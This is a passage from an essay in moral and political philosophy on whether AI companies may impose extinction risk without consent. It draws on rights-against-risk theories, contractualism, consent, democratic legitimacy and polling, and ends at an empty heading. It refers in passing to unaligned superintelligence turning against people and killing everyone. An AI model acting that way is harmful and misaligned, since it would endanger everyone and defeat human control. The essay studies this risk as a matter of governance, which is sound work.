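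Smith thinks the theories go wrong by measuring risk only as probability. If the revolver kills the sleeper, nobody will ask how it could have happened. The bullet had to be in some chamber, just as some set of numbers has to win the lottery. If making toast starts a fire that kills a neighbour, people will want to know what was wrong with the wiring and why nobody put the fire out. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs such a special explanation. Death by roulette has zero abnormality however many revolvers there are, and death from the toast fire is highly abnormal. He proposes that people have a right against acts that make harm to them too normal an outcome.

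This account distinguishes the toast case from the roulette case, which none of the others does convincingly. Smith supports it by arguing that if the toast caused a fatal fire, faulty wiring would be partly to blame, but a man who killed someone at roulette would be fully responsible whatever the odds.

The chemical case is harder for Smith's view. If people downstream swim in the river as usual, harm to them is a normal outcome, and dumping in the river is worse than dumping in the pond. But suppose the river is behind a high fence and trespassing is illegal. Anyone harmed must then have climbed the fence, which needs explaining, so dumping in the river may infringe nobody's rights, even if enough people climb the fence to keep the chance of harming someone at 63%. Smith accepts this, and says that anyone who thinks the river is always worse must appeal to something besides individual rights.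 This is still a serious problem for his view, because a fence that leaves the expected number of victims unchanged has not made people safer overall.

### The comparison with driving

Some defenders of AI development use the problem of paralysis against its critics. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Decker argues that people who judge acts by duties and rights can hardly oppose AI without hypocrisy, because they drive to work though they might run someone over, and play outside though they might catch a disease that then wipes out humanity. If they reply that these risks are much smaller, he thinks they have conceded that only consequences matter.

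The objection works against anyone who claims an absolute right against all risk, but the conclusion about consequences does not follow. McCarthy uses probabilities to measure how heavy a burden is, but still holds that some burdens are too heavy for any benefit to justify. In his theory, rights also help settle who may use force in self-defence and who is owed compensation. Adding up burdens and benefits does not settle these questions by itself.

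The two risks also differ greatly in size. A driver who imposed a one-in-a-million risk on the same resident every Sunday would take about 2,000 years to impose a total risk of 10%.

Drivers can also control the danger. Steigleder argues that someone who drives attentively and follows the rules can be sufficiently sure of not killing a pedestrian who follows them too, and that a general ban on driving would restrict freedom too much. He admits that the example is controversial, since accidents happen every year. But he holds that risks that could kill a great many people are generally prohibited unless there is a sufficient reason to impose them, even when they seem controllable. An AI company has particular difficulty claiming control if, as Hubinger says of Anthropic, it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

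A less convincing reply to Decker is that drivers all impose similar risks on each other. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would accept such an exchange, because each gains the freedom to take normal risks. But children killed on the roads never got to use that freedom, and Steigleder points out that some pedestrians never drive. The exchange is even more lopsided for AI, because hardly anyone outside the companies can impose a comparable risk on them.

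### When everyone shares the same risk

In the river case, one person can be harmed while the next is fine, but in an extinction either everyone dies or nobody does. Each person's chance of dying from extinction therefore equals the chance that it happens.

| Case | Chance of harm to each person | Chance of harm to anyone | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical in the pond | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
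| Chemical in the river | 1 in a million | 63% | 1 |
| Extinction risk of one in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Extinction risk of 10% | 10% | 10% | 800 million |

A polluter can make it likely that somebody gets hurt while keeping each person's risk tiny, but a developer that creates a 10% risk of extinction gives every person on Earth a 10% chance of death. That is 100 times the risk to the neighbour at the pond and 50,000 times the threshold of 1 in 500,000. Holm's challenge matters little here, because 10% is clearly above the threshold even if we don't know exactly where it lies.

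The Risk Thesis and the High Risk Thesis therefore both imply that imposing a 10% risk of extinction on people without their consent infringes the rights of all of them. Steigleder's theory also requires a sufficient reason for imposing such a risk. This supports the assumption, used in the argument against developers, that putting others in serious danger without their agreement needs justification. A justification may still exist, because AI offers far more than the amusement of roulette. McCarthy does not say how much good would be enough, and contractualist theories, under which the question is whether anyone could reasonably reject the risk, may give a different answer.

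Oberdiek's theory is hard to apply to extinction. Traps leave some safe paths open, but an AI that was going to kill everyone would leave none. An AI that was going to be harmless would not close any paths, so if only real restrictions count, its developer would have infringed nobody's autonomy by taking the risk. Steigleder's test avoids this result because it depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand.

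For Smith, whether the risk violates a right depends less on the 10% probability than on how the disaster would come about. Marks says that existing methods cannot robustly align an AI. If so, a superintelligence turning against people would need little explanation, and building one would resemble roulette, whatever the odds. If Newport is right about the limits of language models, extinction would need a lot of explanation, and releasing a chatbot would be closer to making toast. Much also depends on how one describes the act, because "training a language model" makes catastrophe sound more abnormal than "building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control". Smith acknowledges that his account needs a more principled way to choose between descriptions. He also allows that people might have rights against both kinds of high risk, in which case a 10% probability would be enough to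 violate a right, whatever its cause.

The theories give different answers when the chance of extinction is one in a billion, which is about the risk each person faces from a neighbour making toast. Under the High Risk Thesis, imposing that risk infringes no one's rights. Under the Risk Thesis, it infringes everyone's, which makes eight billion very small infringements. The expected number of deaths is eight, but it would also be eight if everyone on Earth made toast once and each slice had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one neighbour, and hardly anyone would object to that. If a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worse, the reason may be that humanity would have no future, or that one company made the choice for everyone. A right that protects each person from their own death does not cover either of these.

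Between these extremes, the choice of threshold matters a great deal. A release with a 1 in 600,000 risk of extinction would fall just below Smith's illustrative threshold and so infringe nobody's rights under the High Risk Thesis, although it would mean about 13,000 expected deaths. Many such releases could together far exceed the threshold even if each stayed below it. Nozick saw the same problem with small risks that add up to a dangerous total. He thought banning all of them would be needlessly strict, but he could not see how people without a central authority would decide which ones to allow.

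## Whether expected benefits can stand in for consent

Consent can make even a very large risk permissible. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patient understands the danger and agrees to it. An AI developer whose project carried the same risk for everyone would have a good defence if everyone had agreed. Hardly anyone has agreed, so the developer needs another justification, and the obvious one is the benefit that people can expect.

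### Why individual consent does not scale

Informed consent in medicine means that a competent patient learns what a treatment involves and what could go wrong, then freely accepts or refuses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this gives a veto to a single layperson. The patient may refuse a life-saving operation for a reason the surgeon finds silly.

The veto does little damage in medicine because a refusal mostly affects the person who refuses, and the surgeon can treat somebody else. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medicine typically involves one patient at a time. Häggström's taxi example also involves few enough people for consent to work. If any of the three passengers refuses to jump the gap, the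 driver waits five minutes. But if a project endangered everyone on Earth and 99.9% of people supported it, the other eight million could still veto it.

Häggström argues that if everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. But if people have anything less than a veto, some will bear the risk without having agreed to it. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it inappropriate to call such an arrangement informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent suits large engineering projects badly. He still thinks AI companies need collective consent through democratic politics, which raises separate questions about who may decide for everyone.

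The closest precedent he finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* discusses proposals such as spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nobody could get consent from everyone the particles would affect, including future generations. People could not opt out of a changed climate, and scientists understand the effects too poorly to inform them properly. All of this applies to superintelligence too. Developers cannot tell people how likely a disaster is, for example.

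Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that other considerations can override the need for states and citizens to consent to solar geoengineering. An AI developer could similarly admit that it lacks consent and claim that the benefits justify going ahead anyway, which would at least be more candid than claiming that people have already agreed.

### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to the risk

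People sometimes show agreement through their actions, which Wong calls implied consent. A developer might see such consent in the popularity of chatbots. But someone who pays for help with emails has agreed to use today's model, and may know nothing about plans for its successors. Cancelling the subscription would not make them safer, because people who never use AI face the same risk of extinction as its heaviest users. An action is poor evidence of consent to a danger when the alternative would not avoid that danger.

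A developer might instead argue that people who accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the roads each year have in effect accepted an equally small risk from AI. Wong objects that inferring consent this way requires an objective method of comparing the risks of different technologies. It also assumes that the values people show as consumers apply outside markets and do not change over time. And it gives great power to experts, who could announce what the public had agreed to without asking anyone.

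The developers' own staff are a better example of implied consent. A researcher at Anthropic who knows Hubinger's estimate and stays has plausibly accepted the risk to their own life, but they cannot accept it on behalf of other people.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

A more promising defence is that people would agree to the risk if they weighed their own interests carefully, whether or not they actually have. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* provides material for a strong version of this defence.

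Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than Russian roulette, the one critics often use. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a daily risk of death that starts small and keeps rising. The operation could kill them immediately, but if it succeeds, they will have many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, because without a breakthrough, ageing and disease will kill nearly all of them within decades. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

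At that rate, a one-year delay would lead to up to 62 million more deaths. This is about 0.8% of the world's population, so if we count only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's own calculations make waiting look more harmful because he assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year. Worldwide, that would be more than 500,000 deaths a day, three times the real number. The assumption is reasonable as an average over several decades, as people now alive grow old, but it overstates the harm of a short delay.

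A more basic problem with the comparison to surgery is that a surgeon needs the patient's agreement. If the patient refuses, the surgeon may argue but may not operate, however much the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. Bostrom himself says the decision depends partly on the patient's tolerance for risk and how much they value years in the distant future. A surgeon has to ask the patient about these things because a heart scan doesn't show them.

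When a patient arrives unconscious after a car crash, doctors presume that the patient would agree to treatment, because the patient cannot answer in time. This is the best precedent for relying on hypothetical consent, but most of the world's adults could answer a question about AI this year.

Guessing what other people would choose is also unreliable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf systematically underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people still value a longer life, but it also gives reason to doubt anyone who claims to know what strangers would accept.

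In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He anticipates the reply that people are confused about their own interests and would favour an early launch if they thought more clearly. He calls this paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that would offer people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Some of Bostrom's cases favour an immediate launch even at that risk. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population rather than unanimous agreement.

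The charge of elitism is too harsh, because Bostrom was asking what would be good for people and said that his analysis did not by itself support any policy. But surgery patients give consent, so anyone who uses the comparison with surgery to defend a launch has to explain what replaces that consent.

It is also unclear why imaginary consent should give a developer any authority. Wong notes that if the authority comes from the values behind the imagined decision, a defender could appeal to those values directly, and consent would add nothing.

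### What a developer could justify to each person

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action must be justifiable to every person it affects, whether or not they have agreed to it. An action is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and the best option is the one that minimizes the strongest individual objection, or "complaint." Contractualists therefore would not let one person die to spare any number of others a headache.

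They disagree about how to treat risk. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, presents an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there are two to choose from:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will probably die.

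Frick would judge the vaccines ex ante, by the children's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The expected value for each child is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2, so Vaccine 2 is better for each child. If a child died, the doctors could tell the parents that they had chosen what was best for that child, given what they knew.

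Scanlon originally judged such choices ex post, by what happens to people afterwards. A child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so on this view the doctors should choose Vaccine 1.

Each approach has consequences that are hard to accept. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that ex post reasoning seems to forbid useful activities such as aviation and bridge building. Ex ante reasoning seems to permit a rule that lets the state force a few randomly chosen people to undergo dangerous medical experiments. Everyone's prospects might improve under this rule, because each person would probably escape selection and benefit from the research. Scanlon first rejected ex ante reasoning for this reason but had come to accept it by 2013. Rüger and Sune Holm still defend the ex post approach.

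Rüger objects that ex ante reasoning gives too much importance to ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he kills the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigures the other 25. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weakest box, a contractualist will tell you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weakest box. The expected value for each is about 9.62 if the villain kills that person and 9.52 if he disfigures the rest, so ex ante reasoning favours the killing. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should change what you ought to choose.

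His objection matters for AI disasters that most people would survive. If a developer expected its AI to kill one person in 26 and greatly help the others, the developer could cite everyone's good prospects only because nobody yet knew who would die.

The dispute between the two approaches matters much less for extinction. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explains that the strength of an ex ante complaint depends on the chance that a particular person suffers the harm, while the strength of an ex post complaint depends on the chance that somebody does. With Vaccine 2, each child has a 0.1% chance of dying, but it is almost certain that some child will die, so the ex post complaint is about 1,000 times stronger. Extinction would kill everyone, so the two chances are equal, the complaint is equally strong on either approach, and no unlucky minority dies for everyone else's benefit.

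However, contractualists have trouble explaining why killing everyone is so much worse than killing one person. In one of Curran's examples, a philanthropist can either save ten patients from certain death or pay for AI security research. The research would cut a country's risk of a fatal AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research can be expected to save 50 lives. But it raises each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million, which gives each citizen a far weaker claim than any patient has. Someone who never adds up different people's claims must therefore help the patients.

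By the same reasoning, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is no harder to justify than a 10% chance of killing one, which is difficult to believe. Some philosophers avoid this result by adding complaints together when each is reasonably strong compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. A complaint about a 10% risk of death would often be strong enough to include, so the number of people at risk would count heavily against a launch.

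### Who would agree to a launch for 20 more years of life

Suppose that success would add 20 years to every life, as in one of Bostrom's cases. By the formula for acceptable risk, someone with L years left gains life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below

20 / (L + 20)

The table compares an immediate launch with never launching.

| Years left without AI | Launch raises life expectancy if risk is below | Change at 10% risk | Change at 30% risk |
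|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | +17.2 years | +11.6 years |
| 40 | 33% | +14 years | +2 years |
| 70 | 22% | +11 years | −7 years |

At a 10% risk, all three people gain. Almost everyone alive would, because even someone with 80 years left gains at any risk below 20%. This is the best case for hypothetical consent, since a developer could truthfully tell nearly everyone that the launch would raise their life expectancy. The argument depends on success helping everyone, including people too poor to pay for new treatments.

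At a 30% risk, someone with 70 years left loses seven years of life expectancy and would have good reason to refuse. But someone with eight years left would lose 11.6 expected years if the launch did not happen. If complaints depend only on expected years of life, the older person's complaint is stronger, and an ex ante contractualist would have to approve the launch. A developer could then justify the risk to young people in the contractualist's sense without having their consent, even though the launch was bad for them and they would have refused it.

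The conflict is sharper if the launch can be delayed. Suppose that waiting five years would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Someone with 70 years left would gain about seven years of life expectancy by waiting, but someone with three years left would die before the launch and lose almost 18. A contractualist who never adds up different people's complaints would have to side with the dying person, even if billions of others would benefit from the delay.

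These calculations assume that people care only about how long they live. A woman with eight years left may have a grandchild with 70. If she values the child's years as much as her own, they have 78 years between them without AI and 118 with it, so her limit falls from 71% to 34%. If the grandchild also values both their lives equally, the grandchild's limit rises from 22% to 34%. This supports the suggestion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that concern for older and younger relatives might roughly cancel out. But concern for descendants who do not exist yet usually favours waiting.

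Other people oppose the project itself. Someone who thinks people should not build machines that surpass them, or who does not want a radically longer life, may see success as no improvement. They would accept no risk to achieve it, and would refuse even a perfectly safe launch. A developer could insist that they would agree if they thought properly, but this treats their values as an error. Wong says of geoengineering that people hold incompatible but reasonable views of the good life and the good society, and that it is difficult to imagine a decision procedure they would all accept.

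So no single limit would have everyone's hypothetical consent. A limit of 34% might suit the grandmother and her grandchild, but it would be too high for a young person and too low for a dying person if each thought only of themselves, and it would be unacceptable to someone who rejected superintelligence altogether.

### Deaths that restraint would leave in place

A developer can reply that delaying superintelligence also lacks consent. Nobody has asked people with terminal cancer whether they agree to a delay, and some would refuse. If superintelligence could have saved them, the delay leads to deaths without consent. Giving everyone a veto would not help, because some people would veto the launch and others would veto the delay.

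The usual answer is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff could not move. Most people think the hospital must not make the gas, although five people will then die instead of one. The hospital would be killing the sixth patient, whereas it would only be failing to save the other five from their illnesses. Similarly, an AI company that does not launch a superintelligence has not caused the diseases that will go on killing people, but if it launched one that killed everyone, it would have caused their deaths.

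The fumes in Foot's example are certain to kill, whereas an AI launch only might. If the fumes had a 10% chance of killing the sixth patient, more people would probably let the hospital make the gas. The distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one may therefore make caused deaths count for more without making the others irrelevant. If causing a death is ten times as bad, a one-year delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of the 0.8 needed if the two were equally bad. A delay that didn't reduce the risk would still be hard to defend to the people who died during it.

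The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. In his example, a man drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and the man watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. The example shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing, but not that it always is. The second man could have saved the child without danger to anyone, while an AI developer can try to save people only by endangering everybody.

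The distinction between killing and letting die also gives less support to a ban than to voluntary restraint. A company that chooses not to build superintelligence fails to help the sick, but a government that forbids the company to build it stops someone else from trying to help them. Cutting a rope that a stranger has thrown to a drowning swimmer is much closer to killing the swimmer than to letting the swimmer die.

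But blocking a rescue is not always wrong. Suppose a police officer stops an ambulance from speeding through a crowded market, and the patient inside dies because of the delay. The officer has not wronged the patient, because the driver had no right to endanger the crowd. Whether a ban on superintelligence is more like cutting the rope or stopping the ambulance depends on whether the developer had a right to impose the risk. The deaths that a delay would allow cannot establish that right by themselves, just as the patient's need did not give the driver a right to endanger the crowd.

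## Who may decide for everyone

The ambulance driver had no right to endanger the crowd, but a town council would have had the right to let ambulances drive faster through the market, accepting some danger to shoppers in order to save patients. The council's speed limit would still apply even if it were foolish and the driver knew a better one.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistaken belief that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. Rost (2026) applies the point to superintelligent AI in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, but it applies equally to AI companies. A developer might make the best available decision without having the right to make it, while a parliament can have that right even if its decision is a terrible mistake.

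### Three accounts of legitimate authority

Philosophers developed their theories of legitimacy for governments, which make laws and force people to obey. The theories fit an AI company less well, because a company that trains a dangerous model doesn't order anyone to do anything. But people can't escape a risk of extinction by moving abroad, as they sometimes can with a bad law.

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. Rawls's reasonable citizens want fair terms of cooperation and accept that others will not share their religion or philosophy. Officials should therefore justify decisions on the most basic questions with "public reasons", which people with very different outlooks can accept. For example, they could cite the chance that AI will cure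 most cancers, but not the belief that creating a greater mind is humanity's destiny, which would persuade only people who already hold it.

Some of an AI company's reasons would pass this test. But the evidence about its models' safety is largely confidential, so citizens cannot examine it, and no constitution authorizes the company to decide how much danger the public should bear. Under Rawls's view, if citizens can endorse the constitution, a legislature elected under it may settle many disputes by majority vote. A parliament might therefore legitimately accept a small risk that a company could not, although a follower of Rawls could reply that everyone's survival is too basic for an ordinary majority to risk.

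Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), says that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see. Everyone tends to misjudge other people's interests and favour their own, so a ruler's promise to weigh all interests fairly is not enough. An equal vote gives each person visible proof of their equal standing. An AI company that decided for everyone would fail Christiano's test even if it gave eight billion people's interests equal weight, because outsiders could not confirm this and their own judgement would count for nothing.

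Christiano thinks people are owed an equal vote when they have roughly equal stakes in a shared world. He thinks fellow citizens usually meet this condition but humanity as a whole usually doesn't. Extinction looks like an exception, because everyone's life is at stake. His theory may therefore support giving everyone in the world a say over extinction risk, even if it doesn't support a world parliament.

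Joseph Raz's account is the most favourable to an AI company. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority is legitimate over you if following its directions would help you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgement would. For example, you have reason not to eat poisonous mushrooms, so you should defer to a botanist who can identify them. Legitimacy on this account does not require a vote. An AI company could argue that people already have reason to want long lives and to avoid extinction, and that its researchers understand better than anyone how to achieve both.

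One problem is that experts on a danger don't necessarily know how much of it other people would accept, just as a botanist knows which mushrooms are poisonous but not how much risk you would take for a good meal. How to trade longer lives against the risk of extinction depends on values that people do not share, and Raz later added that people should decide some matters for themselves even if they decide worse. Another problem, which Rost notes, is that Raz's theory applies only where people can judge an authority's performance for themselves. A company that took a 1% risk of extinction ten times would have about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, so a spotless record would be almost no evidence that it deserved trust. Raz's theory gives more support to an expert regulator with no shares in the company, though the regulator would find it just as hard to show that it deserved trust.

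### Reasonable disagreement and the freedom to innovate

When people disagree only about facts, they can look for the best forecaster, but there is no equivalent for values. Rawls thought that careful, honest people would go on disagreeing because they weigh the same considerations differently and have lived different lives. Suppose one company would accept a 35% risk, another would accept only 4.9%, and both have reasonable values. Being reasonable does not entitle the first company to act on its own limit, because the second company is just as reasonable, and so are millions of people outside both. They need a way to settle the matter that the losers can accept without agreeing that they were wrong, and a fair public procedure offers one.

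A defender of private freedom can argue that when people reasonably disagree about values, they should be free to act on their own. Governments treat religion this way, letting people worship as they please rather than holding a vote on which faith is true. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer extends this attitude to technology. He would allow new inventions by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless there is a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. The defender can add that a vote also imposes values on people, since a healthy majority could stop a dying minority from getting a cure.

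But extinction risk is unlike religion, where people of different faiths can live side by side, because whoever sets the level of risk sets it for everyone. Thierer's exception for serious harm would also apply if the risk is as large as some developers say, and nobody can deal with extinction after it happens. The defender can still deny that the risk is large, but that is a dispute about premise 1.

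A better defence is that elected governments have heard the warnings and could have stopped these companies, but have let them carry on. Perhaps that amounts to permission. Legislatures do not have to approve every private act, and a company that obeys the law has some right to rely on it. A critic might answer that this falls short of consent, because bills stall for many reasons besides approval of what they would forbid. Häggström thinks collective consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. By October 2026, data centres had become prominent in major American races, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). That is closer to Häggström's standard, but voters can learn little from a candidate's view on data centres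 about how much extinction risk that candidate would accept.

Companies also influence how the public sees the choice to build human-level AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two 2024 essays, one by Altman and one by Amodei, and finds that both make the technology's arrival seem inevitable. Both also present the world's poor, who had no part in writing them, as beneficiaries. Two essays are limited evidence, and the paper did not study whether readers believed them. Still, people who think a technology is inevitable may not ask whether anyone should have permission to build it.

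### What collective consent might consist of

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until its development has "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists early signatories as varied as Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The number of signatories later passed 133,000.

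The scientific condition concerns whether building superintelligence would be a good decision, and the public condition concerns whether the decision would be legitimate. Neither sets a numerical threshold. The sentence leaves open how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus, which countries' people count as the public, and who would declare that the conditions had been met.

Carlsmith had not signed when he explained his move to Anthropic, although he supports the right kind of global prohibition until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. He hesitated because he wanted to work out what kind of public support it makes sense to demand for an otherwise safe technology, especially if the demand goes beyond ordinary democratic decision-making. He said he might still sign.

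His hesitation is reasonable. If scientists had made superintelligence safe, the argument against imposing catastrophic risk would no longer be a reason to forbid it. The public condition would then need a different defence, and Häggström supplies one. He expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to upend the labour market and transform society, and he thinks doing this without clear democratic consent would be an injustice. Ordinary legislation might be enough to provide that consent. While the risk remains, however, the public condition serves a purpose, because scientists could agree that the risk was 1% without showing that 1% was acceptable.

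A citizens' assembly could help people reach an informed view. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, then give them time to question experts and debate with each other. Ireland convened 99 citizens, who recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They could only advise, and the authority for the change came from a 2018 referendum, in which two-thirds of voters approved it. In 2021 a Global Assembly on the climate brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world, one for every 80 million. An assembly that small could show what people think after studying AI risk, but it could hardly accept the risk on behalf of everyone who had never heard of the assembly.

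Anthropic has tried something similar on a much narrower question than whether anyone should build superintelligence. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI chatbot should follow, and trained a model on the answers. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) reports that the public's principles overlapped with the company's own by only about half. The resulting model performed equally well on language and reasoning and showed less social bias. Yet the company was free to ignore the participants' answers, and the 79-page document it published in January 2026 to shape Claude's values does not mention the experiment. Abiri praises the document's openness but argues that transparency is not the same as democratic authorisation.

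### What opinion surveys have found

The most detailed survey on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute released alongside the statement. The pollsters interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", along with examples. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

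Later polls put the choice differently. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which respondents chose between caution and competition with China. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, drew respondents for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from online panels that people choose to join. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what companies should do. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the current pace of AI development.

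| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 30% would never develop superhuman AI, 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable, and 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | US registered voters | about 80% favour careful development, and 20% rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China |
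| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | most prefer safety measures to either a ban or no rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | 30% would stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% would slow down |
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders), October 2026 | US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

Americans consistently prefer caution, even when pollsters mention China or the delays that safety measures would cause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Support for a halt is much weaker. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Shortly before the November midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported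 that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all, so opposition may be stronger when pollsters ask specifically about superintelligence.

Campaigners have overstated the results. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it includes about 11% who were content with normal business development and others who took no clear side. Respondents can also agree with proposals that conflict. In Bryson Gillette's survey, majorities supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and also like software, although companies can release software with far less testing than drugs.

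Survey questions about who should decide bear most directly on legitimacy. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that respondents put international scientific organisations first, national agencies a close second and technology companies fourth. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, of RAND, surveyed another 2,000 American adults and found very strong support for monitoring AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but Fox News found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

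A survey can disprove a company's claim that people have already agreed to the risk, but it cannot give the company permission. Respondents make no decision, hear no long argument from either side, speak only for themselves and answer questions chosen by the pollster. If next year's poll found 64% in favour of superintelligence, few of today's critics would accept that as permission for a company to build it. By the same standard, the current polls do not forbid a company to build it. They do give legislators a good reason to take up the question. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that eight in ten Americans want their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

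### Who decided at Trinity

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider a risk to everyone without any poll or vote. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the world. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, took it more seriously. He later called such a reaction "the ultimate catastrophe", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and said that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than taking the risk.

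The air would keep burning only if it gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Where losses came closest to gains, they were about 1.6 times as large, and this happened only at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce. The three nevertheless ended with their cautious call for further work.

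Häggström presents this caution as one that the project ignored, but the three physicists wrote their report in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. They and others had worked on the problem earlier, and some doubt probably remained in July 1945, though it is not clear how much. In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that he thought the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts.

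Roosevelt approved the effort to build an atomic bomb and Truman continued it, so the project had the backing of an elected government. But the physicists seem to have settled among themselves whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Daniel Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that there was no evidence they had ever raised the question with civilian leaders. Wartime secrecy explains why they did not ask the public, but they could have told the president without breaking it.

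Later calculations confirmed that the atmosphere could not ignite, so the physicists probably decided well. They did not decide legitimately by Rawls's or Christiano's standards, because people outside the project could neither examine their reasons nor object. AI companies are in a weaker position on both counts, because no government has commissioned them to build superintelligence in an emergency and they have no equation comparing gains with losses that shows that their work is safe.

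### People in other countries and future generations

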